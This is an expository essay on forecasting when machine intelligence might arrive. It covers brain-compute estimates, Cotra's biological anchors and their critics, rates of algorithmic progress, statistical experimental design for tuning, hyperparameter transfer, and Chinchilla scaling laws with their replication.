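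Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on technology, estimated the brain's computing power from its synapses in 1999. He assumed 100 trillion synapses, each performing 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In 2005 he derived estimates of 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ from working models of hearing and of the cerebellum. He also gave an upper bound of 10¹⁹ for simulating an individual personality, which allows a thousand calculations per spike for activity in the receiving neuron's branches.

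Most of the older estimates based on synapse counts probably assume too high a firing rate. By one calculation that Carlsmith cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He therefore assumed 0.1 to 1 spike per second, whereas several predecessors had assumed about 100. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses every second. Carlsmith found up to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible, allowing for learning and for how a neuron combines its inputs.

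| Estimate | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | switching operations in the brain | 10¹² |
| Moravec, 1988 | retina, scaled by neurons | 10¹³ |
| Moravec, 1998 | retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | synapses × 200 per second | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | upper bound for one personality | 10¹⁹ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | spikes at synapses, with learning | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

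The table counts different kinds of operations, and several entries share the same assumptions, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. For example, if a synapse does something much more complicated than an addition, every estimate based on counting spikes is too low.

Physics gives a looser but more independent check. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain cannot erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith considered arguments of this sort and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, with less than a 10 per cent chance that the task requires more than 10²¹.

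### Why enough hardware is not a date

Computers of that speed already exist. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2020. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the most powerful data centre in May 2026 had the raw processing power of about 760,000 brains. If the central estimate is anywhere near right, processing speed stopped being the obstacle years ago, though a particular machine may still have too little memory or move data too slowly.

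Computing power is not the only thing missing, as research on the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows. Biologists have had a map of the roughly 7,000 connections between its 302 neurons since 1986, and on Carlsmith's figures a very modest computer would be fast enough to simulate them. Yet in 2020 he reported that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of conditions. Better maps may not be enough either. Two neuroscientists tried the standard techniques of their field on a simulated 1970s microprocessor, every part of which they could observe and alter. They found interesting structure but could not work out how the chip processes information.

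In the early 1970s, AI researchers had computers that did about a million operations a second. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, thought these were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought they were a million times too slow. He later argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers' computers do. His evidence was the 1990s, when the computers available for robotics finally became about a hundred times faster and robots began to drive long distances at speed. But programs also improved in those years, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from hardware.

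The two positions are easier to reconcile once machines learn their own programs. Training uses computing power to produce software that nobody could have written by hand, so more hardware can help to supply the missing method. Training also takes far more computation than running the finished program. In one case that Carlsmith cites, an image classifier used about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture and 10¹⁹, a billion times as much, to learn how. A forecaster who accepts this has to estimate training compute, and the speed of a brain is only one input to that estimate.

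### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate in a 2020 draft report how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of the time, and when a developer could afford that much. She defined a transformative model as one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a model might not cover the full range of human intellectual work. She warned that many of her numbers were "very much in flux".

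For the first question, Cotra used comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation a human brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain does 10²⁴ FLOP in the billion seconds between birth and age 32. Cotra thought this figure was far too low, because engineers' products are usually less efficient than nature's, and because such a low figure would imply a substantial chance that some game-playing program of 2019 had already used enough compute to be transformative. After her adjustments, the median for this anchor was about 10²⁸ FLOP.

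The evolution anchor counts the computing in all nervous systems since the first neurons, as if evolution had been one enormous training run. Cotra assumed about 10²¹ animals alive at any time, with the average one computing as much as a nematode worm. A rough check is possible with the 7,000 connections of *C. elegans*. If each connection performs one operation a second and the process lasted 600 million years, or 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is

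7 × 10³ × 10²¹ × 1.9 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP

Her median was 10⁴¹.

Between these extremes, Cotra placed three anchors based on neural networks. They assume a model that performs about as many operations as a brain while taking in the same amount of data. The model's size is estimated from the proportions of existing networks, and it determines how many examples the model must learn from. The length of each example is hard to estimate. A model predicting the next word needs only a second's worth of text to learn whether it did well, but a model running a company might need years of data. Cotra called this the effective horizon length and considered values from one second to a billion seconds.

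| Anchor | Median training compute, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of one brain | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, examples of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome: as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| All of these are much too low | – | 10% |

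For the second question, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount of computing needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025, up to 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. Epoch AI summarised the results as about an 8 per cent chance of a transformative model before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra reported as 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

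Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, brought her median forecast for transformative AI forward to about 2040. She put the probability at 15 per cent by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, and she now thought it more likely that training on short examples would be enough. AI had also progressed faster than she expected.

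### What recent models can test

The largest known training run, Grok 4's in 2025, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This can't be compared directly with the figures in Cotra's table, because hers assume 2020 methods and later methods need less compute for the same result. The usual correction is to multiply training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year, which gives effective compute. If efficiency improved threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the gain over five years is 3⁵ = 243, and Grok 4's effective compute is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is twelve times the lifetime anchor and about a thousandth of the next anchor up.

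Grok 4 did not have an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution, which counts against the lifetime anchor. If that anchor had implied a 70 per cent chance that a run of this size would succeed, and the other anchors had implied almost none, the failure would cut its weight from 5 to about 1.6 per cent and hardly change the rest of the table. A failed run tests only the anchors whose compute estimates it has exceeded, so most of Cotra's probability remained untested in 2025. A success could test more of it. If a transformative model appeared at an effective compute of 10³⁰, it would show that all the anchors above that level were too high.

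Even this limited test depends on the correction for algorithms. If efficiency had improved by only 1.3 times a year, Grok 4's effective compute would be 1.9 × 10²⁷, which is below the lifetime anchor.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective from Astral Codex Ten, argues that existing models also rule out the short-example anchor, because they can already do tasks that take people hours. This confuses the length of task a finished model can complete with the length of example it needed in training. Developers trained these models largely on predicting the next word, with examples about as short as possible, and later on longer exercises. If models trained mainly on short examples can do these tasks, the evidence favours the lower requirement, as Cotra concluded in 2022.

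### Whether the comparison can date anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, rejected the whole approach in 2021. He argued that brains and machines use computing too differently for us to infer how much one will need from how much the other uses. By comparison, a brain runs on about 20 watts of electric power, but nobody would have predicted that machine intelligence would arrive in the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. Researchers are also searching for machine intelligence in a different way from how evolution found the brain. Unless somebody can convert steps of evolution's search into steps of the researchers' search, he thought, the total computing for evolution can't be used to predict when the researchers will finish.

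Yudkowsky pointed out that Cotra's proposal called for about ten trillion times as much computing as the single brain on which earlier forecasters had relied. If the same biological fact can support estimates so far apart, the estimates must depend mostly on other assumptions. He expected eventual success, because brains show that the problem has a solution and people keep working on it. But he thought the date could not be predicted, since forecasters had almost never got the timing of a new technology right until a couple of years before it arrived.

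Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful because he read it as a way to set limits. Training one huge model is a crude way to get a transformative machine. If this would become affordable around 2050, and people may find a cleverer way before then, 2050 is a soft upper bound on the date. On this reading, the differences between how brains and machines work do not matter, provided that the crude way would work.

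The argument depends on that proviso. Yudkowsky answered that ignorance of how to build the machine might raise the computing requirement by more than the factor Cotra had allowed for it, in which case her distribution is not a good upper bound either. The evolution anchor comes closest to a real bound, since a process of roughly that size did once produce intelligence. But repeating it would require an environment that selects for intelligence as the natural one did, and the figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP counts only the computation done by nervous systems. The shorter anchors require the further assumption that gradient-based training on some available data leads to the right abilities.

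Developments since then have supported Cotra on one point. Yudkowsky expected new kinds of method to make her calculations irrelevant, and Astral Codex Ten judges that this had not happened by 2026. More compute continued to produce more capable models, and developers could still express most improvements in method as a multiple of compute. Compute has therefore been a useful measure of progress, but that doesn't show that any anchor correctly estimates how much would be enough.

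The blogger Nostalgebraist had a narrower complaint, that an elaborate model with many anchors really depended on one or two growth rates. The anchors span thirteen powers of ten, from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor. Effective compute would cover that range in 13 years if it grew tenfold a year, but would take 43 years if it only doubled each year. Nostalgebraist was thinking mainly of hardware, and mentioned almost in passing that the rate for algorithms rested on a single paper about image classifiers.

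### How fast better methods lower the requirement

The rate of algorithmic progress turned out to matter most, and Cotra had written that she spent the least time on it of the four main parts of her model. The paper she relied on measured how much compute image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 needed to match AlexNet, the classifier that had started the revival of neural networks in 2012. The last of them needed 44 times less than AlexNet. She also had a colleague's reading of a 2013 survey of six fields, and figures for software that solves mixed integer programs, a type of optimisation problem.

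| What improved | Time for the requirement to halve | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7× |
| Optimisation software on fixed hardware, 1996–2017 | 13 months | 1.9× |
| Six fields, from a survey of 2013 | 13 to 36 months | 1.3× to 1.9× |
| Cotra's assumption for a transformative model | 2 to 3 years | 1.3× to 1.4× |
| Frontier AI, as Epoch AI estimates it | 7.6 months | 3× |

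Cotra chose a slower rate than her sources gave. Those sources all concerned narrow problems with clear tests, which many researchers could work on directly. A transformative model doesn't exist yet, so nobody can test ideas on it directly, and improvements have to carry over from other tasks. Such a model may also need several abilities that each require separate progress. Her argument was reasonable, but it moved her estimate in the wrong direction.

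Differences in the assumed growth rate of effective compute compound over the years. In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs to Cotra's model with Epoch AI's figures, which included projections for the next few years. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who had extended her model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year. Crox's figure was 10.7, the product of about 3.6 for compute and 3.0 for algorithms. The middle anchor of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is 3 × 10¹¹ times the roughly 10²³ used for GPT-3 in 2020. Growth of 3.6 times a year would cover that gap in about 21 years, and growth of 10.7 times in about 11. When Crox put the new rates into Davidson's version and left the estimate of how much computing a mind requires unchanged, the estimated date moved from 2043 to 2030.

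Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely partly because they refer to different tasks and levels of performance. Easy ways to reduce computation may soon run out at a level of performance that was already within reach in 2012, while more remain to be found at the frontier. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the measured rate of progress can vary tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Even a correct estimate of the rate at AlexNet's level of performance was therefore a poor guide to the rate at the frontier.

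The size of the training run matters as well, because some methods save more compute in a large run than in a small one. Suppose a new design needs as much compute as the old one in a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in size. A university group testing it at 10²⁰ FLOP would measure a fourfold gain, a company training at 10²⁴ FLOP would measure a 64-fold gain, and both would be correct. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, seems to be partly of this kind, since its advantage over the recurrent networks it replaced grows with scale.

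The two factors multiplied to get effective compute are therefore not independent. In the example, a company that moved from 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ FLOP would see its algorithmic efficiency rise sixteenfold without any new invention. If much of the recent threefold annual gain came about this way, efficiency will improve more slowly when training runs stop growing. In that case, a forecaster who slows the hardware trend after 2027 but leaves the efficiency factor at 3 will expect machine intelligence too soon.

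## Experimental design as a way to find good machines with few trials

Researchers improve their methods largely by trying out designs and keeping the ones that work. Progress therefore depends partly on how many trials they need and how much time and money each one takes. Statisticians began working on this problem in the 1920s, when Ronald Fisher planned crop experiments at Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station. A crop trial takes a whole season, so Fisher wanted to answer several questions with each one.

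Applied to machines, the argument has three premises: a machine's design is a list of adjustable settings, some combination of settings makes the machine intelligent, and statistical methods can find such a combination in a practical number of trials. If all three hold, success is more likely and closer than the huge number of possible designs would suggest.

In his 1958 lecture, Good listed fifteen properties of the cortex and asked how much importance a designer should attach to each. A few, like susceptibility to mental illness, are no use as design choices. But a designer could include or omit most of the others, such as inhibitory connections, all-or-none firing, random local wiring and several types of neuron. Fifteen yes-or-no choices allow 2¹⁵ = 32,768 different machines. Good did not say how to choose among them, but statisticians already knew how to get a first estimate of fifteen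 effects from sixteen trials.

### Three factors in eight runs

In a factorial experiment, the experimenter tries every combination of the chosen levels of several factors. *The 2ᵏ⁻ᵖ Fractional Factorial Designs* (Box and Hunter, 1961) works through an example with three factors, each at a low or a high level. The factors could be any three settings of a machine, and a higher result is better.

| Run | A | B | C | Result |
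|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | low | low | 2 |
| 2 | high | low | low | 10 |
| 3 | low | high | low | 8 |
| 4 | high | high | low | 12 |
| 5 | low | low | high | 6 |
| 6 | high | low | high | 8 |
| 7 | low | high | high | 6 |
| 8 | high | high | high | 4 |

Raising A alone adds 8 to the result of run 1, raising B alone adds 6 and raising C alone adds 4, but raising all three together gives a result of only 4 (run 8). Somebody who varied one factor at a time would see the three separate gains and naturally combine the changes next, hoping for a result near 20.

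The factorial experiment avoids this mistake. To estimate the effect of A, the experimenter subtracts the average of the four runs with A low from the average of the four with A high, which gives 8.5 − 5.5 = 3. The same eight results give an effect of 1 for B and −2 for C. They also show interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. With C low, raising A adds 6 on average, but with C high it adds nothing. Statisticians define the interaction as half the difference, here (0 − 6)/2 = −3. The best of the eight machines has A and B high and C low.

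The design is also economical. If random error gives each result a variance of σ², the difference between two averages of four has a variance of

σ²/4 + σ²/4 = σ²/2

An experimenter who varies three factors one at a time needs four settings, the starting point and one change for each factor. To match the precision of the eight-run factorial design, the experimenter must run each setting four times, for a total of sixteen runs, and still cannot detect interactions. The saving grows with more factors. If the factors do not interact, an experimenter can estimate fifteen effects from sixteen well-chosen runs as precisely as from 128 runs that vary one factor at a time.

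An early experiment on neural networks found an interaction between how inactive inputs were coded and how many inputs were active. C. Kesler and G. Nagy, in a note in *Collected Technical Papers, Volume 2* (Rosenblatt, 1963), tested whether an artificial neuron learns faster when an inactive input counts as 0 or as −1. They trained a unit with five inputs to sort patterns into two classes. When four inputs were active, the unit needed 58 per cent as many rounds of training with −1 as with 0, but when one was active, it needed 20 per cent more with −1 than with 0. An experimenter who had tested only one of these kinds of pattern would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

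### Leaving out most of the runs

A full factorial experiment doubles in size with every added factor, so Box and Hunter describe fractional designs, which omit most of the combinations. The experimenter can study a fourth factor, D, without extra runs by keeping the eight runs above and setting D high whenever an odd number of A, B and C are high. In their example, this half of the full experiment gives effects of 5.4 for A and 7.6 for C, while the effects of B and D are smaller than 1 in magnitude. Adding the other eight runs changes the two large effects only slightly, to 5.6 and 7.7.

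The drawback is that the experiment can't distinguish the effect of D from a three-way interaction of A, B and C, because D is high exactly when an odd number of the others are. Box and Hunter accept this because interactions among three or more factors are often negligible when a result varies smoothly with the settings. Good made the same assumption in his theory of the brain, and wrote in his 1965 monograph that a statistician nearly always "believes or hopes" that high-order interactions will be negligible.

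If, in addition, only a few factors matter, an experiment needs far fewer runs. Box and Hunter mention designs that study sixteen factors in 32 runs, where the full experiment would take 65,536. If no more than three of the factors have any effect, those 32 runs include every combination of their settings, whichever three they are.

But thinking machines may not be like this. Suppose a machine has ten yes-or-no features and works only if all ten are right. One combination in 1,024 succeeds and the rest fail completely. A fractional design of 32 runs then has a 3 per cent chance of including the successful combination. If it misses, the experimenter has 32 identical failures and no hint of where to look next. Campaigne's search through six parameters was manageable only if the searcher could settle three of them first. Fractional designs similarly depend on the experimenter being able to see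 partial success.

Many settings are quantities, such as the number of connections per unit, and testing them at two levels gives only a rough picture of their effects. In 1951 George Box and K. B. Wilson, of the British chemical company ICI, published a method that treats the result as the height of a landscape, or response surface. The experimenter runs a small factorial design around the present setting and estimates the slope in each direction. With effects of 5.4 for A and 7.6 for C, the steepest path upward raises C by 1.4 units for every unit of A. The experimenter follows that path until the results stop improving, then repeats the process. Near the top, where the slopes are small, the experimenter uses a larger set of runs to fit a curved surface and calculate its peak. With ten factors, such a surface has 66 coefficients, so fitting it takes at least 66 runs.

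The method can stop at a local maximum that is not the highest one. Campaigne thought this had happened in biological evolution, with each species at a local maximum, which he called a trap. He compared search to exploring a territory, where the difficulty depends on how far one can see. Crossing a plain towards a distinctive peak in daylight is easy, but "thrashing through the jungle in the dark" is not.

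### Good's algorithm

The experimenter still has to calculate the effects from the results. An experiment with n two-level factors has 2ⁿ results and 2ⁿ quantities to calculate, counting the overall average. Each quantity is a sum of all the results with plus or minus signs, so calculating them directly takes about 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 4ⁿ additions and subtractions.

Frank Yates, Fisher's colleague at Rothamsted, found a quicker way in the 1930s. One takes the results in pairs, writes down the sums of all the pairs and then the differences (second minus first), and does this n times. The three-factor example takes three passes:

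| Result | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 32 | 56 | average: 56 ÷ 8 = 7 |
| 10 | 20 | 24 | 12 | A: 12 ÷ 4 = 3 |
| 8 | 14 | 12 | 4 | B: 1 |
| 12 | 10 | 0 | −8 | A with B: −2 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | −8 | C: −2 |
| 8 | 4 | −4 | −12 | A with C: −3 |
| 6 | 2 | −4 | −12 | B with C: −3 |
| 4 | −2 | −4 | 0 | A, B and C together: 0 |

Each pass takes 2ⁿ additions or subtractions, so the total is n × 2ⁿ. For ten factors this is 10,240 instead of 1,048,576.

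In *The Interaction Algorithm and Practical Fourier Analysis*, Good (1958) stated exactly how the two calculations are related and extended the method to factors with more than two levels. The large table of plus and minus signs is the product of n simpler tables that are mostly zeros, and applying the simpler tables one after another takes far less work. He also described similar shortcuts for Fourier analysis, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies.

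These short cuts were a step towards the fast Fourier transform, which digital signal processing came to rely on. Cooley and Tukey (1965) built on Good's method and made the transform famous in *An algorithm for the machine calculation of complex Fourier series*. They reduced the work for N data points from about N² operations to about N log N. Rockmore (1999) calls Yates's procedure a less general version of the same transform, and the International Union of Crystallography notes that Carl Friedrich Gauss essentially had Cooley and Tukey's algorithm by 1805.

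The algorithm is a weak reason to expect machine intelligence, because it reduces the arithmetic but not the number of trials. A full experiment with ten factors still requires 1,024 machines, and building or training them costs far more than adding up their scores.

### Tuning neural networks

Designers of neural networks now face Fisher's problem whenever they choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate (how far each training step changes the model). Trying three values of each of ten hyperparameters would take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 training runs. In 2012 James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio showed that choosing combinations at random usually works better than such a grid. If each trial has a 5 per cent chance of landing among the best 5 per cent of combinations, the chance that at least one of sixty does so is

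1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

The formula doesn't depend on the number of hyperparameters, but it also doesn't measure how good the best 5 per cent of combinations are. If only one combination in a million is any use, the same 95 per cent chance of finding one takes about three million trials. Random search beats a grid, and fractional designs work, because usually only a few factors matter. If only one of two hyperparameters matters, nine trials on a grid test three values of it, while nine random trials test nine.

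Bayesian optimisation also uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. A program fits a statistical model to the results so far, and the model predicts the score at every untried setting and how uncertain that prediction is. The program then runs the trial with the best prospect of an improvement and fits the model again. This resembles Box and Wilson's climb, except that the model covers the whole range of settings, so the program may leave one promising region for another. DeepMind used the method to tune AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, before the 2016 match against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo was already very strong, but the tuned version won 66.5 per cent of its games against the untuned one.

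None of this makes sixty trials affordable when one training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so designers would like to tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one. In his 1962 essay, Good cited a warning from the information scientist Robert Fairthorne, who told him that experiments on artificial neural nets with too few components might be very misleading. Fairthorne compared this to the scale effect in mechanical engineering, where a small model may behave differently from the full-sized machine.

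Part of this scale effect arises because an artificial neuron adds up signals from all the units in the layer below. If a training step moves every weight slightly in a helpful direction, a neuron with sixteen times as many inputs changes its total by about sixteen times as much. A learning rate that suits a small network can therefore ruin the training of a large one. Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out how to adjust starting weights and learning rates, layer by layer, so that a training step has about the same effect however wide the network is. They called the scheme the maximal update parametrisation, or µP. In 2022 Yang and colleagues used it to transfer settings between models. According to *σTransfer* (2026), they tuned a model with 40 million parameters and applied the settings to one with 6.7 billion, almost 170 times as many. The search used about 7 per cent of the compute needed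 to train the large model once.

### How far settings transfer

Copying settings without such a correction is unreliable. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that the large model may then perform no better than the small one, whereas µP guarantees consistent improvement with width. That guarantee comes from a theory of infinitely wide networks, which implies that the best settings eventually stop changing as networks grow. But a designer needs them to have almost stopped changing by the size of the small model. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) finds that this often happens in practice, for reasons that remain poorly understood. So the main evidence that settings will transfer to a new scale is that they transferred at earlier ones.

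Recent experiments mostly support transferring settings between networks of different sizes, within limits. *µpscaling small models* (2026) reports that the best settings generally transferred among networks of different widths, but its language models had only eight layers and were at most 2,048 units wide. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites findings that transfer works mainly in the early stages of training. To make transfer last, designers must also adjust weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step.

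*Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that approximate calculations in particle physics, found that only two choices strongly affected performance, the learning rate and the regularisation (measures such as weight decay that stop a model from fitting noise). Few trials should be enough when so few choices matter. But only the learning rate carried over from small networks to large ones, so the physicists still had to tune the regularisation at each size.

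Some of the theory may also be unnecessary in practice. µP differs from the standard scheme in several ways, but *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found that one change to the standard scheme, in the learning rate of the layer that turns words into numbers, was enough to make its settings transfer about as well. A rule for width also does not automatically cover other ways of enlarging a network. Networks that grow by handling more wave frequencies needed a separate rule, which *Maximal Update Parametrization and Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer for Fourier Neural Operators* (2025) derived.

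### What a search cannot find

All these methods search a space that somebody has already described. If no machine in that space can think, better statistics only helps the designer to find the best of the failures. A single artificial neuron makes this easy to see. It fires when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold θ. Suppose it should fire when exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights w₁ and w₂, that requires

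θ > 0, w₁ ≥ θ, w₂ ≥ θ and w₁ + w₂ < θ

The second and third conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ is at least 2θ, which contradicts the fourth. So no setting works, and a search for one could go on forever. Adding a layer of neurons between the inputs and this neuron makes a solution possible. Kesler and Nagy's comparison had a similar limit. They proved that a unit with an adjustable threshold can solve exactly the same problems whether inactive inputs count as 0 or −1, so choosing the better option made learning faster but did not let the unit solve any new problems.

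The transformer is a harder case. Most of the language networks it replaced were recurrent, meaning they read a sentence one word at a time and carried a summary forward. In 2017 a team at Google dropped the recurrence and relied instead on attention, an operation that lets each word draw information directly from all the others.

On one reading, the transformer's inventors changed the space of designs being searched. A year earlier Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, also at Google, had trained a program to design the repeating unit of a recurrent network, and it found one that beat the best human designs on a standard test of text prediction. But every candidate was a recurrent unit, so the program could not have produced a transformer however long it ran. Campaigne thought that researchers spend more effort on questions than on answers, and that a well-posed question is usually answered soon. Whether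 a language network needs recurrence at all may have been a question of that kind.

On the other reading, the team searched a larger space that already existed. Researchers had been adding attention to recurrent networks since 2014, and most of the transformer's other parts were familiar too. If recurrence and attention are factors that can each be present or absent, the transformer is one of four combinations, and a factorial experiment would have included it. An experiment that varied one factor at a time could easily have missed it, because without recurrence or attention, the words in a network have hardly any way to affect one another.

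Much of the second reading's appeal comes from hindsight. Nobody in 2016 had a list of every part a language network might do without, and a list long enough to be safe would have had too many entries to test in combination. Somebody had to think of recurrence as optional before any experiment could remove it. The first reading therefore seems closer to the truth, although the discovery also shows that a new space may be only one change away from an old one.

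Tuning still matters after such a step, because a new design rarely works best at the old design's settings. A researcher who changes the architecture but leaves the learning rate alone is varying one factor at a time and may discard a good idea. Tuning that takes few trials lets researchers test more new designs fairly, which should bring success sooner if one of those designs is good enough.

The direct saving in time is modest. Suppose a company would otherwise do ten full-sized tuning runs before its final one. If it tunes on small models instead, using 7 per cent of the compute of one full run in total, the compute it needs falls from 11 runs' worth to 1.07, about a tenfold saving. With training compute growing fivefold a year, that equals about a year and a half of growth. Few companies would really do ten such runs, so the true figure is probably smaller, and a company that already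 tunes on small models can't make the same saving again.

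## Predicting large machines from small experiments

Fairthorne warned Good that small neural nets can mislead, as engineers' scale models can. A bridge that is ten times as long, wide and high as its model weighs 1,000 times as much, but its beams have only 100 times the cross-section. Each square centimetre of cross-section carries ten times the load, so an exact enlargement of a sound model may collapse. Engineers still use models because they know how weight and strength change with size and can correct for it.

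Researchers have looked for a similar rule for neural networks. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, to its size, data or training compute. It is meant to forecast how well a large network will perform before anyone pays to train it. If such forecasts are reliable, they quantify part of the hardware argument's bridge premise, that more computing yields more ability.

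### How researchers fit a scaling law

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. At a loss of 1.94, p is typically e^−1.94, or about 14 per cent.

To fit a scaling law, researchers train many small models, systematically varying the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, and record each model's final loss. They choose a formula for the loss with a few unknown constants and find the values that best fit the results. They then use the formula to predict the loss of a model much larger than any they have trained, given its N and D. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the total compute is about 6ND.

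In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They found that loss fell as a power of model size, data and compute, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The exponent for compute was about −0.05, so ten times the compute multiplied the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. They also calculated that for every tenfold increase in compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Developers then trained very large models on modest amounts of text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on 300 billion tokens.

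Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded instead that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. They based this on over 400 models trained at DeepMind, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. For the computing power used for Gopher, that meant a model a quarter the size trained on over four times the text. They trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on most of their tests and scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, which was more than seven points higher than Gopher's score.

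The earlier advice was wrong partly because of how the small experiments were run. Developers lower the learning rate gradually over a training run, and a model does best when this schedule matches the length of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and read off losses partway through. Those losses were higher than short runs with matching schedules would have reached, so small amounts of data looked less useful than they were. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the line through the best runs curves slightly, so projections from very small models differ from those based on larger ones. This kind of error is close to what Fairthorne feared, and it affected some of the most expensive models of 2020 and 2021.

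### The formula and its constants

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is a floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model and the third the penalty for having finite data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla they give

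1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times the compute, divided equally, N and D each grow by √10, or about 3.16 times:

1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86

With ten times as much compute, the part of the loss that training can remove falls by 29 per cent. The probability that the model typically assigns to the right token rises from about 14.4 to 15.5 per cent, which seems a small gain for that much compute.

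Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce these constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They read the data for 240 runs off a published graph, taking size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour. When they fitted the same formula to these points, they got rather different constants.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
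| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| a | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| b | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Loss at Chinchilla's size and data | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss with ten times the compute | 1.86 | 1.92 |

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to two errors. Hoffmann's team had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent for a data set of 100 billion tokens. The team's fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best fit, which made the results look far too precise. Hoffmann's team reported that the exponent for the growth of model size was between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require some 600,000 training runs.

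At Chinchilla's size, the two sets of constants give losses only 2 per cent apart, but the predictions diverge at larger scales. With the original constants, reaching a loss of 1.80 would take about 220 times Chinchilla's compute. With the new ones, 1.80 is below the floor, so no amount of compute would reach it. The new floor has a standard error of 0.03, however, so 1.80 may still be possible. A low floor with a slow approach fits the small runs almost as well as a high floor with a fast approach, and distinguishing between them requires much larger runs.

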